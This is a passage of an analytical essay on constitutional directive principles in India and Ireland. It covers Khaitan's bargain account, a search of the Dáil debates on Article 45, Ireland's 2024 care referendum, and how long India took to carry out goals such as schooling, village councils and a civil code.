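All but one member signed the constitution. Seth Govind Das, a cultural nationalist, said he was not fully satisfied but found it "a matter of gratification" that cow protection and Hindi had a place in the text. There are also signs of deliberate bargaining. On 5 November 1948 Ananthasayanam Ayyangar asked members to withdraw their amendments on village government, and promised to propose a directive principle on the subject himself. Two weeks later the chair abruptly moved the debate on directive principles ahead of those on citizenship and fundamental rights. Khaitan suspects that the chair did this to win over the hostile groups, though he acknowledges that the debates do not settle the question.

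None of this shows that the dissenters would have refused to sign without their clauses. Khaitan finds it difficult to say how far they would have gone to stall the process. After the killings around Partition, few people wanted another breakdown, and Nehru was enormously popular. The claim that the bargain secured the dissenters' signatures has to pass the same counterfactual test as any other claim about what the principles achieved.

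The political scientist Christophe Jaffrelot gives a more cynical account. He thinks Ambedkar defused the Gandhians by putting their demands in articles that had "no practical implication". At least one member of the Assembly, Hussain Imam, complained at the time that the principles were there "just to silence criticism". Khaitan replies that the dissenters were clever people who would not have fought so hard for nothing, and that Ambedkar put goals he cherished himself, including free primary education, in the same chapter. Ambedkar's inclusion of his own goals is better evidence than how hard the dissenters fought, because on Khaitan's account the dissenters wanted symbolic recognition, and people will fight hard over a symbol that has no practical effect.

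If Khaitan is right about the bargain, a directive principle can succeed even if its goal stays unmet for decades. The Gandhians waited until 1992 for a constitutional amendment that gave village government a firmer basis, and India still had no uniform civil code when Khaitan wrote. Neither delay shows that the clauses failed to hold the Assembly together. Ayyangar's clause on villages, for example, could have served its whole purpose by the time members signed. But winning consent is different from getting a goal invoked, enacted or achieved, so a successful bargain is not evidence that politics later enforces the goals.

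The University of Oxford's workshop report, *Tarunabh Khaitan on ‘Directive Principles and the Expressive Accommodation of Ideological Dissenters’*, notes that the Muslim League and the communists were absent from the bargain, which casts doubt on how serious the framers were about getting agreement from every group. Khaitan's own account differs slightly, counting a remnant of the League and a marginal communist presence among the members. Even so, the Communist Party launched an armed insurrection in 1948, and directive principles on livelihood and wealth did not prevent it. Such principles may work only on people who are already close to agreement.

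The workshop report also calls for tests of the argument in other divided societies. Sri Lanka is a discouraging case. Khaitan cites Benjamin Schonthal, who argues that a similarly gradual accommodation of religious divisions in Sri Lanka's constitution made religious conflict worse. Khaitan answers that nobody can be certain how much conflict there would have been without it. That is true, but it applies equally to his suggestion that India's bargain may have been key to its constitution's survival.

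### Voters rarely choose a single clause

Voters judge a government's whole record at once, which weakens Ambedkar's electoral argument. Someone who wants free schooling may still support the governing party because she trusts it on prices or national security, so a government can neglect a popular goal and still win comfortably.

Unlike individual voters, an organised group such as a trade union or a religious association can follow one goal for years, tell its members when a minister breaks a promise, and offer its support to a rival. Political enforcement probably depends more on such groups than on the electorate as a whole, so Ambedkar's argument is more plausible for some goals than for others. Cow protection had a committed movement behind it, whereas children out of school could not vote, and their parents were mostly poor and had little time to lobby.

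A list written to satisfy every faction also sets no priorities for a government. In India, banning alcohol and providing schools are both constitutional goals, but a state that bans alcohol gives up tax revenue that might have paid for schools. A minister criticized over one goal can point to progress on the other. The conflict is sharper in Bangladesh, where the constitution makes Islam the state religion while a directive principle commits the country to secularism, which the text defines as including an end to political status for any religion. Politicians on either side can accuse the other of ignoring the constitution.

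Khaitan regards this sort of contradiction as useful because it lets a divided society keep arguing under one constitution. Ambedkar might have added that elections are for setting priorities. Both points are reasonable, but they leave directive principles with a smaller role than the word "directive" suggests. The principles put subjects on the agenda, but the parties still decide what gets money and time. The compromises that helped people agree on the constitution are also why it is harder to hold anyone to it.

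### What this view predicts

If directive principles work through politics, we would expect governments and their opponents to cite them in policy debates, and laws that pursue the goals they set to follow. Citations should be most common for goals that remain disputed and unmet. Goals with organised supporters should advance before popular goals without them, and progress should speed up when those supporters enter government.

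Most of this would also happen if the text had no influence. A socialist government redistributes land because it is socialist, and it will cite the constitution if a clause is convenient. Better evidence would come from political actors who went against their earlier preferences, such as a party that dropped its opposition to a bill after critics cited a directive principle.

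## The view that they reveal commitment without creating it, and the Irish record

A change of mind like that would suggest that the text had created some commitment. Kenny and Musgrove McCann doubt that constitutional text can often do this. They see directive principles as an attempt to create a political culture. They argue that writing down a goal adds little if politicians and voters already care about it, and cannot make them care if they do not.

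By culture they mean the assumptions, values and habits of thought that officials and citizens bring to reading a constitution. These shape how people read a new clause, even one written to change them. A constitution's authority helps, but its wording stays fixed while politics changes. They therefore think such a clause works best as a focal point for people who already share its aim. They accept that a text may sometimes help to create a culture or keep an existing one from eroding, but they expect large effects to be rare. They reject the harsher view that directive principles are a design defect.

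The Irish article allows a rough comparison, because it tells judges to leave the principles alone and politicians to take guidance from them. Irish judges complied almost completely, even in the Supreme Court's most activist years. Kenny and Musgrove McCann mention one exception, in 1972, when the High Court referred to Article 45 in recognising an implied right to seek employment. Politicians, however, mostly ignored their instruction. Kenny and Musgrove McCann suggest that judges found it easy to believe that courts had no business with social policy, while politicians never absorbed a comparable belief about their own duty to carry the principles out.

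This difference could also arise because judges can comply with Article 45 by doing nothing, whereas ministers have to find money. But Indian judges had a similar instruction that was just as easy to follow, and they used interpretation to get around it. That supports the cultural explanation, at least for judges.

This explanation risks being circular, because one can always attribute action on a principle to a supportive culture and inaction to the lack of one. A proper test would measure support for the goal before adoption, perhaps from party programmes and budgets, and compare countries that had equal support but different constitutional texts. Kenny and Musgrove McCann did not attempt this. They say the reasons for the Irish failure are hard to know, and suggest that the principles may have lacked a political champion who kept repeating why they mattered.

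Hirschl and Rosevear (2011), in *Constitutional law meets comparative politics*, raise a similar doubt about rights that courts do enforce. They report no correlation across countries between how strongly courts protect social welfare rights and how much welfare governments provide. They also consider the strength of unions and the left, and how committed a country was to welfare apart from its constitution. If these political factors explain most of the variation in welfare, enforceable wording may also reflect existing commitment more than it creates it.

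### The search of the Dáil debates

Kenny and Musgrove McCann tested the Irish principles by searching the debates of the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, from 1937 to the end of the summer term of 2021. They searched one decade at a time, using overlapping terms such as "Article 45" and "directive principles", and looser combinations that might catch a speaker who got the name wrong. Each ran the search separately, then they compared results and classified each reference together.

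They kept only substantive references, in which a speaker used the principles to attack, defend or shape a policy. They left out debates about whether Article 45 protects social rights adequately, along with three mentions that were too slight or unclear, which left 66 references.

| Period | Substantive references | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| First ten years, 1938–1947 | 30 | 3 |
| 1948–1957 | 10 | 1 |
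| 1958–1997 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 1998 to summer 2021 | 6 | about 0.25 |

The first opposition appeal to Article 45 came in January 1938, less than a month after the constitution took effect. William Norton, the Labour leader, compared the article's promises with an unemployment assistance measure that he thought grossly inadequate. The next day another opposition deputy, John Esmonde, cited the article against an agriculture bill that he said would put beef exports in the hands of a few. Over the following years deputies cited Article 45 in debates on the central bank, rents, industrial relations and school closures. The most ambitious attempt was a 1942 motion in which three deputies asked the government to give effect to the article "without further delay". They wanted proposals for useful work at adequate pay for every adult citizen able and willing to do it.

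Almost all these speakers were in opposition, and the government rarely answered them in the same terms. By 1940 one deputy was complaining that this made the article "meaningless". A small group, above all Norton and his colleague Davin, kept raising the article. Patrick McGilligan seemed surprised to come across the principles in 1946, while searching the constitution for something to support his amendments to a bill. In 1959 John A. Costello, who had led two governments, guessed that 70 per cent of deputies and 95 per cent of the people had never read them.

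Kenny and Musgrove McCann are nearly right when they write at one point that only the opposition ever invoked the principles, but their own record includes a few exceptions. De Valera cited them as head of government in 1944, and Michael McDowell did so twice as minister for justice, in a vague answer about youth crime in 2003 and in a debate on tax in 2006.

The decline after 1947 could mean that the principles failed from the start and the opposition slowly stopped trying. Kenny and Musgrove McCann think this more likely than that the principles worked for a while and politicians then forgot them. They add that early opposition deputies liked to quote the constitution to annoy de Valera, who had largely written it. If so, even the thirty references of the first decade overstate how seriously anyone took Article 45 as a guide to policy.

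If political enforcement depends on supporters reaching office, Article 45 had a good chance of being carried out in 1948, when Norton joined a coalition government and became minister for social welfare. References to the article fell over the next ten years, although it came up in a 1951 debate on social insurance. Kenny and Musgrove McCann found no law enacted by that government or any other that refers directly to the principles. As leader of the Labour Party, Norton would presumably have wanted social insurance even without Article 45.

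Besides McDowell's two, there have been four substantive references since 1998. During the 2009 banking crisis, an opposition deputy cited the clause on credit to argue for nationalising troubled banks, but nothing came of it. In 2015 another deputy used the article to argue against concentration in the beef industry, much as Esmonde had in 1938. The other two came in 2021, in connection with a private member's bill on principles of social welfare, which the house defeated.

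These years included a bailout by the European Union and the International Monetary Fund, long spending cuts, a housing crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic, so deputies had many occasions to cite Article 45. The record also counts against the modest hope that a written goal protects existing commitments in hard times. No speaker in the six references used the article's pledge to the old and infirm to oppose a particular cut in support for them.

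### Limits of the evidence

The search left out the Seanad, the upper house, partly to keep the task manageable and partly because senators have little control over spending. Senators may have cited Article 45 more often, but they could not have forced the government to pay for it.

A more serious limit is that politicians may have followed the principles without mentioning them. Kenny and Musgrove McCann did not check whether speeches or statutes borrowed the wording of Article 45 without naming it. Having read widely in the debates, they doubt such a search would find much. They also ask why a government following the principles would not say so, especially when its opponents accused it of neglecting them.

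Ministers may have had a reason not to cite Article 45 even if it influenced them, because citing a standard invites others to apply it. A minister who uses the article to justify a pension increase, for example, gives the opposition a way to attack the next budget. The ministers' silence is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than Kenny and Musgrove McCann suppose, though this does not explain as easily why the opposition also stopped citing the article.

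The search also measures how the goals were invoked, which is little evidence of whether they were carried out. Ireland may have pursued several of them for reasons other than Article 45. The historian Donal Coffey has compiled a table of laws from before 1937 that might correspond to the article, which fits the idea that the drafters partly wrote down what the state was already doing. A similar table of later laws would help show whether legislation on these subjects increased after adoption.

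Some of the references that Kenny and Musgrove McCann excluded are relevant to the charge that weak provisions do harm. In these, speakers opposed adding enforceable social rights to the constitution, arguing that the directive principles already protected the same interests. Critics of directive principles predicted this kind of excuse, though it does not prove that the stronger rights would otherwise have passed.

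Article 45 may have had a similar effect in court, giving judges a reason not to protect the social welfare it promised to promote. *Fortieth Amendment of the Constitution (Care) Bill 2023*, a briefing for members of the Irish parliament (McLaughlin and Loughnane, 2023), reports that judges have cited the article to support the view that there are no constitutional rights to social welfare. Its example is *TD v Minister for Education*, a 2001 Supreme Court case. Kenny and Musgrove McCann, however, cite the same case as showing that the directive principles had no influence.

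### What adopting a goal tells an observer

A written goal can be informative even if it changes nothing. Voters cannot see a government's intentions directly, so they look for signals, meaning acts that reveal them. An act works as a signal only if a committed government is more likely to do it than an uncommitted one.

Suppose voters think there is a 30 per cent chance that a new government is committed to reducing poverty. Committed governments put the goal in the constitution 90 per cent of the time. Uncommitted ones do so 60 per cent of the time, because an unenforceable clause is popular and has few drawbacks for them. These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

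Out of 100 such governments, 30 are committed and 27 of those adopt the goal. The other 70 are uncommitted and 42 of those adopt it. A voter who sees a government adopt the goal knows that it is one of these 69, of which 27 are committed:

P(committed, given adoption) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 39%

The voter should therefore raise the estimate only from 30 to 39 per cent. Suppose instead that adopting the goal is demanding enough to deter most insincere governments, so that only 10 per cent of uncommitted ones do it. Seven uncommitted governments then adopt the goal alongside the same 27 committed ones, and the estimate rises to 27 out of 34, or 79 per cent.

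Making the goal enforceable could deter governments that don't intend to carry it out. A government that means to build schools loses little if a court can order it to, while one that doesn't may lose a great deal. But enforcement can deter sincere governments too. Ireland's Department of Finance feared how judges would interpret vague clauses, and a committed government might share that fear. If only 45 per cent of committed governments accepted an enforceable goal, adoption would raise the estimate to about 66 per cent instead of 79.

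Voters can learn more from a government's refusal to adopt a goal than from its adoption. In the case where adoption is easy, 31 of the 100 governments leave the goal out, and only three of those are committed. Voters who see a government refuse should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that it is committed from 30 to about 10 per cent, a much larger shift than adoption produces. This may be one reason such clauses spread, since a government that declines to endorse help for the poor looks bad even if the endorsement would have meant little.

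The example also shows how a written goal can seem to work when it has no effect. Adopting the goal doesn't make any government more committed, but 39 per cent of the adopters are committed, against 10 per cent of the rest. A researcher who compared the two groups would probably find less poverty among the adopters and might credit the written goal.

A signal also goes out of date, because it is evidence only about the people who sent it. By the banking crisis of 2009, voters could learn almost nothing about the ministers in office from the 1937 decision to adopt Article 45. But de Valera governed Ireland for most of the constitution's first two decades (until 1948, from 1951 to 1954, and from 1957 to 1959). If adoption had revealed a strong commitment to Article 45 as a working guide, his governments should have used it often.

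### The referendum on care

On 8 March 2024 the Irish government asked voters to replace one weakly worded duty with another. Article 41.2 of the constitution recognises the support that "woman" gives the state "by her life within the home". It requires the state to "endeavour to ensure" that economic necessity does not force mothers into work "to the neglect of their duties in the home". The article is not one of the directive principles, and courts can apply it, but in *Rejecting Lip Service or Validating 1930s Family Values* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) the legal scholar Maebh Harding writes that it works more like a directive principle than a social right. She writes that it never gave women useful economic support. Judges called its wording weak and rejected legislation that would have given married women property rights in the family home. Letting courts apply a clause may therefore achieve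 little if the clause only requires the state to try.

A Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality, set up by parliament, considered a replacement in 2021. According to McLaughlin and Loughnane, about 81 per cent of its members voted for a stronger obligation, under which the state would take "reasonable measures" to support care in the home and the wider community. They quote Conor O'Mahony, a law professor at University College Cork, as saying that this wording followed South Africa's constitution. Courts there can declare a policy unreasonable and require the government to reconsider it. The Irish government instead proposed an Article 42B that recognised the care family members give one another and said the state "shall strive to support" it. In 2016 a government task force had even suggested putting a duty to support carers in Article 45.

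Ministers gave conflicting accounts of the new verb, "shall strive". The Irish Times' *Care referendum proposals would have ‘real effects’, says AG in unpublished advice* (2024) quotes the equality minister, Roderic O'Gorman, telling the Dáil that it created "a clear mandatory obligation", whereas "endeavour" had delivered no tangible benefits. He told the Seanad that the duty was justiciable and that people would test it in court. In The Irish Times' *Leo Varadkar unsure Citizens’ Assembly wording on carers stronger than proposed amendment* (2024), the Taoiseach (head of government), Leo Varadkar, defended the same wording, saying that elected representatives needed discretion over spending and that if everything went into the constitution the courts would decide instead. He also doubted that the Assembly's wording, "reasonable measures", was any stronger.

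Critics thought the clause would do very little. O'Mahony said people would have no remedy except "political campaigning" if future governments ignored it. Laura Cahillane, a law lecturer at the University of Limerick, called it "purely symbolic". Newstalk reported that the Free Legal Advice Centres, a human rights organisation, judged it "as ineffective as" the article it would replace. In *Tom Clonan on why he voted no in the care referendum*, the senator and disability campaigner argued that the government had picked "strive" so that nobody could enforce state support for care.

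Clonan treated the choice of verb as a signal of the government's commitment. The government had seen a stronger version and declined it, which an uncommitted government would be more likely to do. Varadkar argued that a government could care about carers and still decline, because very strong language on care, with none on cancer treatment, would distort later decisions about money. That is a fair reason for a committed government to refuse, so the refusal is weaker evidence of low commitment than Clonan thought.

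The day before the vote, The Ditch's *There is therefore uncertainty as to the likely meaning and effect* published extracts from advice that the attorney general, Rossa Fanning, had sent O'Gorman in December. Fanning noted that "strive" already appears in Article 45.1, which courts cannot enforce, so judges had given little guidance on what it means. He could not say whether they would treat it as a stronger duty than "endeavour". The Irish text, which prevails if the two versions conflict, used a different word for "strive" than Article 45 does, and he thought this might point to "a more aspirational commitment".

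But Fanning also wrote that there was "little doubt" that courts would give the duty real effect. He expected many lawsuits, often from highly vulnerable people, and warned of "significant financial implications". The Department of Finance had raised a similar worry about the social clauses of the 1930s. Article 45 had finally influenced a national debate, mainly by creating uncertainty about the meaning of a verb.

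Both sides said the advice supported them. In The Journal (2024), the Green senator Pauline O'Reilly said it showed the government would have to spend more on care to avoid legal trouble. Peadar Tóibín, a member of the Dáil for the conservative party Aontú, said it confirmed there was no legal obligation to provide services. Marie Baker, the judge who chaired the Electoral Commission, said "strive" "obviously" meant to try, or try very hard.

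Voters rejected the amendment by 1,114,404 to 393,053, on a turnout of 44.35 per cent, according to Referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Fortieth Amendment of the Constitution (Care) Bill 2023*. The Irish Times' *Record referendum defeats indicate voters ‘do not trust the Government’* (2024) reported that the No share of nearly 74 per cent was the highest in any Irish referendum.

### What the No vote can show

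The survey evidence suggests that confusion and anger at the government influenced Irish voters more than any considered view about courts, so they may not have rejected the proposal because they saw it as an empty promise. Harding also blames confusion and anger, though she calls the result "a loss for political constitutionalism", the idea that politicians should have the main job of carrying out constitutional commitments.

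The Electoral Commission's *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2024) interviewed 3,557 people as they left polling stations. Asked why they had voted No on care, 25 per cent of No voters mentioned a lack of clarity or information, 16 per cent saw no need for change, and 12 per cent objected to vague or confusing wording. Only 8 per cent mentioned a fear that the state would have less responsibility for care, and 6 per cent mentioned distrust of the government. These percentages are rough. The survey recorded a No vote of 66 per cent, well below the real one, probably because No voters were more likely to refuse an interview.

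A complaint about vagueness can also mean two things. Some voters may have feared that "strive" would oblige the state to do too little, and others that judges would make the state do too much, and Fanning's advice gave grounds for both fears.

How people voted in the other referendum held that day, on extending the constitutional definition of the family beyond marriage, is more helpful. Some campaigners who wanted enforceable rights for carers and disabled people recommended voting Yes to that proposal and No to the care clause. Twelve per cent of those surveyed voted this way, slightly under a fifth of all the No voters on care. Some of them surely had other reasons, and some people who wanted stronger wording must have voted No to both. Still, 54 per cent of those surveyed rejected both proposals, and the family amendment had nothing to do with the word "strive". Most of the opposition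 to the care clause probably had little to do with whether courts could enforce it.

Voters could not use the ballot to ask for a firmer duty, such as "reasonable measures", or to delete the old article without replacing it. Anyone who voted No because "strive" was too weak helped to keep a clause that requires the state only to "endeavour".

The campaign did lead to one promise. Under public pressure over the state's poor record on disability services, Varadkar committed his government to ratifying an optional protocol to the United Nations disability convention. That pressure came from an argument over constitutional wording, even though voters then rejected the wording.

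A Yes vote would not have shown that the clause worked either. Ireland already paid carers a means-tested allowance and a yearly grant. In November 2023, before publishing the amendment, the government also announced a scheme to improve pensions for people who had cared for someone for more than twenty years. If Article 42B had passed, a later minister could have presented that scheme as the state striving to support care.

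## Which of India's goals were carried out, and how long it took

Khaitan counts at least 131 Indian statutes since 1950 that mention the country's directive principles. He offers the figure as an answer to people who assume that politicians ignore any duty a court won't enforce. Ireland's parliament, by contrast, has apparently never passed a law that refers directly to its own directive principles.

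He counts ordinary acts of the national parliament or a state legislature that mention directive principles in general or name a particular one. He leaves out regulations, executive orders, and what he believes is a vast number of statutes that pursue one of the goals without saying so. He does not explain how he searched the statute books, so the count is hard to repeat. He also gives no total to compare it with. India's legislatures have passed many thousands of acts since 1950, and those that cite the principles are a very small share of them.

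About 47 of the 131 statutes date from 1969 to 1977, years Khaitan associates with Indira Gandhi's "left-wing populism". That is about five a year, compared with fewer than two a year in the other years. Her government had both ideological and legal reasons to cite the redistributive principles. A 1971 amendment shielded laws that pursued two of these principles from some constitutional challenges, so a drafter who named them could hope to prevent landowners and companies from challenging the law in court.

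Nearly all the citations appear in preambles or statements of objects, where legislators explain a law's purpose without imposing a duty on anyone. Khaitan found a few exceptions. An excise law in Uttar Pradesh, as amended in 1970, uses the principles to guide officials' discretion. An Assam law, as amended in 1965, allows the state government to intervene when a municipality breaches the principles.

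Even a sincere citation of a directive principle does not show that the principle caused the law. One of Khaitan's examples is the 1996 act that created Himachal Pradesh's commission for women. Parliament had already set up a national commission through a 1990 act, and other states were creating their own. Himachal's legislators therefore had a model and a reason to copy it, apart from anything in the constitution.

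Khaitan also lists nine constitutional amendments that cite directive principles as a reason. According to the Legislative Department's *The Constitution (Amendment) Acts*, the earliest took effect on 18 June 1951, less than seventeen months after the constitution itself. It protected laws that took estates from the zamindars, landlords who had collected rent and revenue under British rule. This was quick, but Congress, the party that led the independence movement and then governed India, had promised to abolish the zamindars even before the constitution existed.

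### Eight goals and their delays

The history of individual goals is more informative than the count. The delays below run from January 1950, when the constitution took effect, except for legal aid, which became a directive principle in January 1977.

| Article and goal | Main measure | In force | Delay in years | What remains undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48: ban on cow slaughter | State bans, such as Uttar Pradesh's 1955 act | 1956 | 6 | Some states, mostly in the north-east, have no ban |
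| 39A: free legal aid | Legal Services Authorities Act, 1987 | 1995 | 18 | Civil legal aid has little money |
| 50: separation of judiciary and executive | Code of Criminal Procedure, 1973 | 1974 | 24 | Executive magistrates keep some powers |
| 40: village councils | 73rd Amendment, 1992 | 1993 | 43 | States decide how much power to hand over |
| 41: right to work | Rural employment guarantee, 2005, and its 2025 replacement | 2006; 2026 | 56 | No national guarantee in towns |
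| 45: free schooling to age fourteen | 86th Amendment, 2002, and Right to Education Act, 2009 | 2010 | 60 | Many pupils learn little |
| 47: prohibition of alcohol | State bans, such as Bihar's | 2016 | 66 | Most states license and tax alcohol |
| 44: uniform civil code | Uttarakhand's code, 2024 | 2025 | 75 | No code for the whole country |

These dates show when laws were enacted, not when they produced results, and several depend on which law is used. The alcohol entry would show no delay if it used Gujarat, which inherited a 1949 ban from Bombay. The list also favours goals with a recognisable legal step. Others, such as securing a living wage for all workers or preventing concentrated wealth, have no obvious finishing point, and including them would make the record look worse.

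**Village councils.** Most states passed laws on village councils in the 1950s, but state governments often postponed elections or suspended the councils for years. The 73rd Amendment requires elections every five years and reserves at least a third of the seats for women. It has brought more than a million women into local office. *Constitution Amendment India* (2008), a study by the secretariat of the Lok Sabha, India's lower house, credits changes of this kind with helping to build "an egalitarian society", though parliament's own staff are not neutral judges of its work. The amendment lets each state decide which powers its councils receive. Khaitan notes that Congress, the party that had passed the amendment, promised in its 1999 manifesto to take village self-government further.

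**Judges and the executive.** Under the colonial system, the official who ran a district also supervised the magistrates who tried criminal cases there. Congress first called for an end to this in 1886, but once in power it had no urgent reason to give up a convenient arrangement. In 1948, H. N. Kunzru warned that dropping the original three-year deadline would make it seem that the reform could wait. The national reform took 24 years, although nobody can know whether governments would have met the deadline. Some states acted well before the 1973 criminal procedure code placed judicial magistrates under the high courts. That code left a separate class of executive magistrates, who can, for example, forbid public gatherings, and the code that replaced it in 2024 kept them.

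Uttar Pradesh and Bihar both banned cow slaughter in 1955, despite Nehru's opposition. That year he threatened to resign as prime minister if parliament adopted a national ban proposed by Seth Govind Das, the cultural nationalist who had welcomed the directive principle on cow slaughter in 1949. Parliament rejected the bill, but Nehru could not stop the states from passing their own bans.

Prohibition has a less orderly history. Madras passed a prohibition law in 1937, more than a decade before the constitution took effect, and ended its ban in 1971. Andhra Pradesh and Haryana introduced bans in the mid-1990s and dropped them within about two years. Bihar's chief minister, Nitish Kumar, promised women's groups a ban before the 2015 state election, imposed it the next year and defended it as consistent with Article 47. The article did not start the policy, and it was in force when all three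 of the earlier bans were repealed.

**Work.** The 2005 employment guarantee entitled each rural household to 100 days of paid unskilled manual work a year. Congress had returned to office in 2004 leading a coalition that needed left-wing parties' votes, and campaigners against hunger and rural poverty had pressed hard for the law. Households that used the guarantee averaged only about 50 days a year in the mid-2020s.

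Parliament passed a replacement for the 2005 act in December 2025. The new law replaced the old one on 1 July 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Historic Operationalisation of the VB–G RAM G Act Across All Rural Areas* (2026), a government press release. The guarantee rose to 125 days, and Onmanorama (2026), an Indian news site, put the interim allocation at 95,692 crore rupees, or about 957 billion. The People's Archive of Rural India's *Viksit Bharat-Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* (2025) explains that the national and state governments share the cost. Under the 2005 act, the national government had paid all wages for unskilled work. If poor states struggle to fund their share, the longer guarantee could produce fewer days of work. The Wire's *Modi Government Announces MGNREGA Will Be Repealed on July 1* (2026) describes protests and concern about the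 effect on relations between the national government and the states.

Article 41 does little to settle that argument. Its text, reproduced in the Parliamentary Standing Committee's *The Constitution (Eighty-Third Amendment) Bill (India), 1997* (1997), requires the state to make "effective provision" for the right to work "within the limits of its economic capacity and development". Supporters of either law could claim that theirs met this requirement.

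**A uniform civil code.** Uttarakhand, a state governed by the BJP, passed a uniform civil code in February 2024. The code applies the same rules on marriage, divorce and inheritance to people of different religions but exempts the scheduled tribes, a constitutional category of indigenous communities. Goa already had a common civil law, but it was inherited from Portuguese rule and so did not result from Article 44.

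### Schooling, from 1950 to the present

Article 45's ten-year deadline for free schooling passed in January 1960. Education ministry statistics put gross enrolment in the first five classes at about 43 per cent in 1950–51 and 62 per cent in 1960–61. In the next three classes, which children usually attend from eleven to fourteen, it rose from about 13 to 23 per cent. The state was far short of its goal even by this measure, which tends to overstate coverage because it counts pupils of any age but divides by the number of children of the official age.

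The deadline also had no obvious effect on the trend. Enrolment in the older classes rose about ten points in the decade before 1960 and about ten more in the decade after. If the deadline had been driving the expansion, one would expect faster growth beforehand or slower growth afterwards. Voters did not punish the government for missing it either. Congress won the 1962 general election with a large majority, which counts against Ayyangar's claim that elections were the real sanction behind the principles.

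Governments then set new deadlines, which had no more legal force than the old one. The 1986 national education policy promised free and compulsory schooling up to age fourteen by 1995, and a 1992 revision moved the target to the end of the century.

The Supreme Court made education an enforceable right in 1993, in *Unni Krishnan v. State of Andhra Pradesh*. Private medical and engineering colleges had challenged state controls on their fees, and to decide what the state owed to students, the judges had to consider whether the constitution contained a right to education. As Abeyratne explains in *The Right to Education in the Indian Constitution and Case Law*, they held that education was part of the right to life in Article 21, building on earlier cases that had read that article as a right to live with dignity. They used Article 45 to define the right, so that every child could claim free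 education up to the age of fourteen, after which the state's duty depended on its resources.

The missed deadline had apparently not made ministers act any faster, but it was part of the judges' reasoning three decades after it passed. They pointed out that Article 45 was the only directive principle with a time limit, and that the state had already taken more than four times as long as the article allowed. Khaitan reads their criticism of legislative inaction as implying that they would have left the matter alone if legislators had done their job.

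Parliament took another nine years to amend the constitution. ESCR-Net's *Unni Krishnan, J.P. & Ors. v. State of Andhra Pradesh & Ors*, a case summary from a network of human rights groups, presents the amendment as the state's response to the ruling. Official documents support that account. The Parliamentary Standing Committee, which examined an earlier version of the amendment in 1997, set the text of Article 45 beside an extract from what it called the "landmark case". The official reasons attached to the final bill, reproduced in the Government of India's *The Constitution (Eighty-sixth Amendment) Act, 2002* (2002), begin with Article 45 and include the admission that "we could not achieve this goal even after 50 years". Ministers may have had other motives, but these documents are much better evidence of influence than a passing citation in a preamble.

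The new right began at age six, whereas the judges' version had no lower age limit. For younger children, parliament rewrote Article 45 as a directive principle under which the state "shall endeavour to provide" early care and education, this time with no deadline. Parliament also gave parents a duty to provide opportunities for education. Shankar and Tyagi, in *Socio-Economic Rights in India*, note that K. M. Munshi had tried to secure a right to primary education in an early draft of the constitution, so parliament was returning to an idea the framers had rejected.

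The government could choose when the amendment took effect, and successive governments waited until 1 April 2010, when the act that set out the details also came into force. This was more than seven years after the amendment passed and fifty years after the original deadline. The act bars state schools from charging fees, requires governments to provide a school within reach of every child, and requires most private schools to give a quarter of their entry places to disadvantaged children.

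Most of the growth in enrolment came before the right took effect. Surveys for the education ministry estimated that the number of children aged six to thirteen who were out of school fell from 13.5 million in 2005 to 8.1 million in 2009, before the act took effect, and then to 6.1 million in 2014. The slowdown does not show that the act failed, because the last children to enrol are usually the hardest to reach. But the earlier fall coincided with a large national programme of school building and teacher recruitment that began in 2001, before either the amendment or the act.

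Learning has improved much less than attendance. The education charity Pratham, which surveys rural households across India and tests children at home, found that about 96 per cent of children aged six to fourteen were enrolled in school in 2010 and 98 per cent in 2024. In both years, only about half the children in the fifth class could read a text meant for the second. Article 45 promised education without defining it, so a government can come close to full enrolment while many children still cannot read well.

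### What separates the goals that advanced

The firmness of a principle's wording explains very little about whether it was carried out or how long that took. Shankar and Tyagi list the verbs in the directive principles and argue that all of them express mandatory duties. Their list groups the clauses on cows, schooling and the civil code under "endeavour", yet these goals took 6, 60 and 75 years to produce the laws in the table. A principle added in 1976 directs the state to "take steps" to give workers a part in managing industry, the same words used in the clause on separating the judiciary, but Parliament has never passed a general law on workers' participation.

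The precision of a goal's wording is not a much better guide to whether it was carried out. The civil code is among the most exact goals in the chapter, and it has made the least national progress. The clause on village councils specifies only "such powers and authority as may be necessary", yet it led to a constitutional amendment. Precision mainly makes failure easier to see. That helped in the schooling case, because the judges could name the age, the service and the deadline the state had missed, but India's lack of a civil code was obvious without a precise standard.

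Only the schooling goal kept its deadline in the final Constitution, so any conclusion about deadlines rests on one that was missed and one that the Assembly removed. Governments took 24 years to separate the judiciary from the executive, which they had no deadline for, and 60 years to bring a right to schooling into force despite the deadline. But schooling is a far bigger task, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of deadlines. The schooling case does show that a deadline can matter long after it is missed, and through an institution that its authors did not expect to use it.

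Cost is a more plausible explanation, since lack of money was the usual excuse, but it does not consistently match the order in which the goals were carried out. A ban on cow slaughter costs the treasury little and came early, while schooling is expensive and came late. But the civil code is also cheap and did not come early. Legal aid costs a tiny fraction of the interim allocation for rural jobs, yet its budget shrank. The employment guarantee is among the costliest measures on the list, and it passed before the right to schooling took effect. Ambedkar had tried to rule out lack of money as an excuse. Shankar and Tyagi quote him explaining that the framers chose the word "strive" so that governments would keep trying even in hard circumstances.

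These exceptions suggest that officials care less about how much a goal costs than about who will be angry if they do or don't fund it. Cow protection had an organised movement and prevailed in the states over the objections of a very popular prime minister. Campaigners also helped win the employment guarantee and Bihar's prohibition. But organisation is not enough. The Gandhians had wanted self-governing villages since before independence and waited 43 years for an amendment, partly because stronger village councils threatened state politicians. Supporters of a civil code are well organised, but so are its opponents. Organisation is not always necessary either, since parliament passed a legal aid statute without a mass movement of poor litigants, though the lack of one may explain legal aid's small budget.

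The remaining factor is whether a party in power wanted the goal anyway. This accounts for the legal aid clause, Uttarakhand's civil code and the rapid abolition of the zamindars. Yet Congress had demanded separate courts for sixty years before independence and then took 24 years to provide them nationally. The BJP promised a uniform code in 2014 and held a majority in the lower house for the next ten years without enacting one. A party may sincerely want something in opposition but find that it has more to lose once in government.

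The explanation that fits best is that a goal gets carried out when the governing party wants it, or needs the votes of people who do, and no powerful group stands in the way. Many state governments met both conditions on cow slaughter, but the BJP has met only the first on a national civil code. This explanation was chosen with the results already known, and with eight goals and at least five possible factors, other combinations would fit nearly as well. A fairer test would be to predict which of the neglected principles will advance next and see whether the prediction holds.

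### What the Indian record implies for the three views

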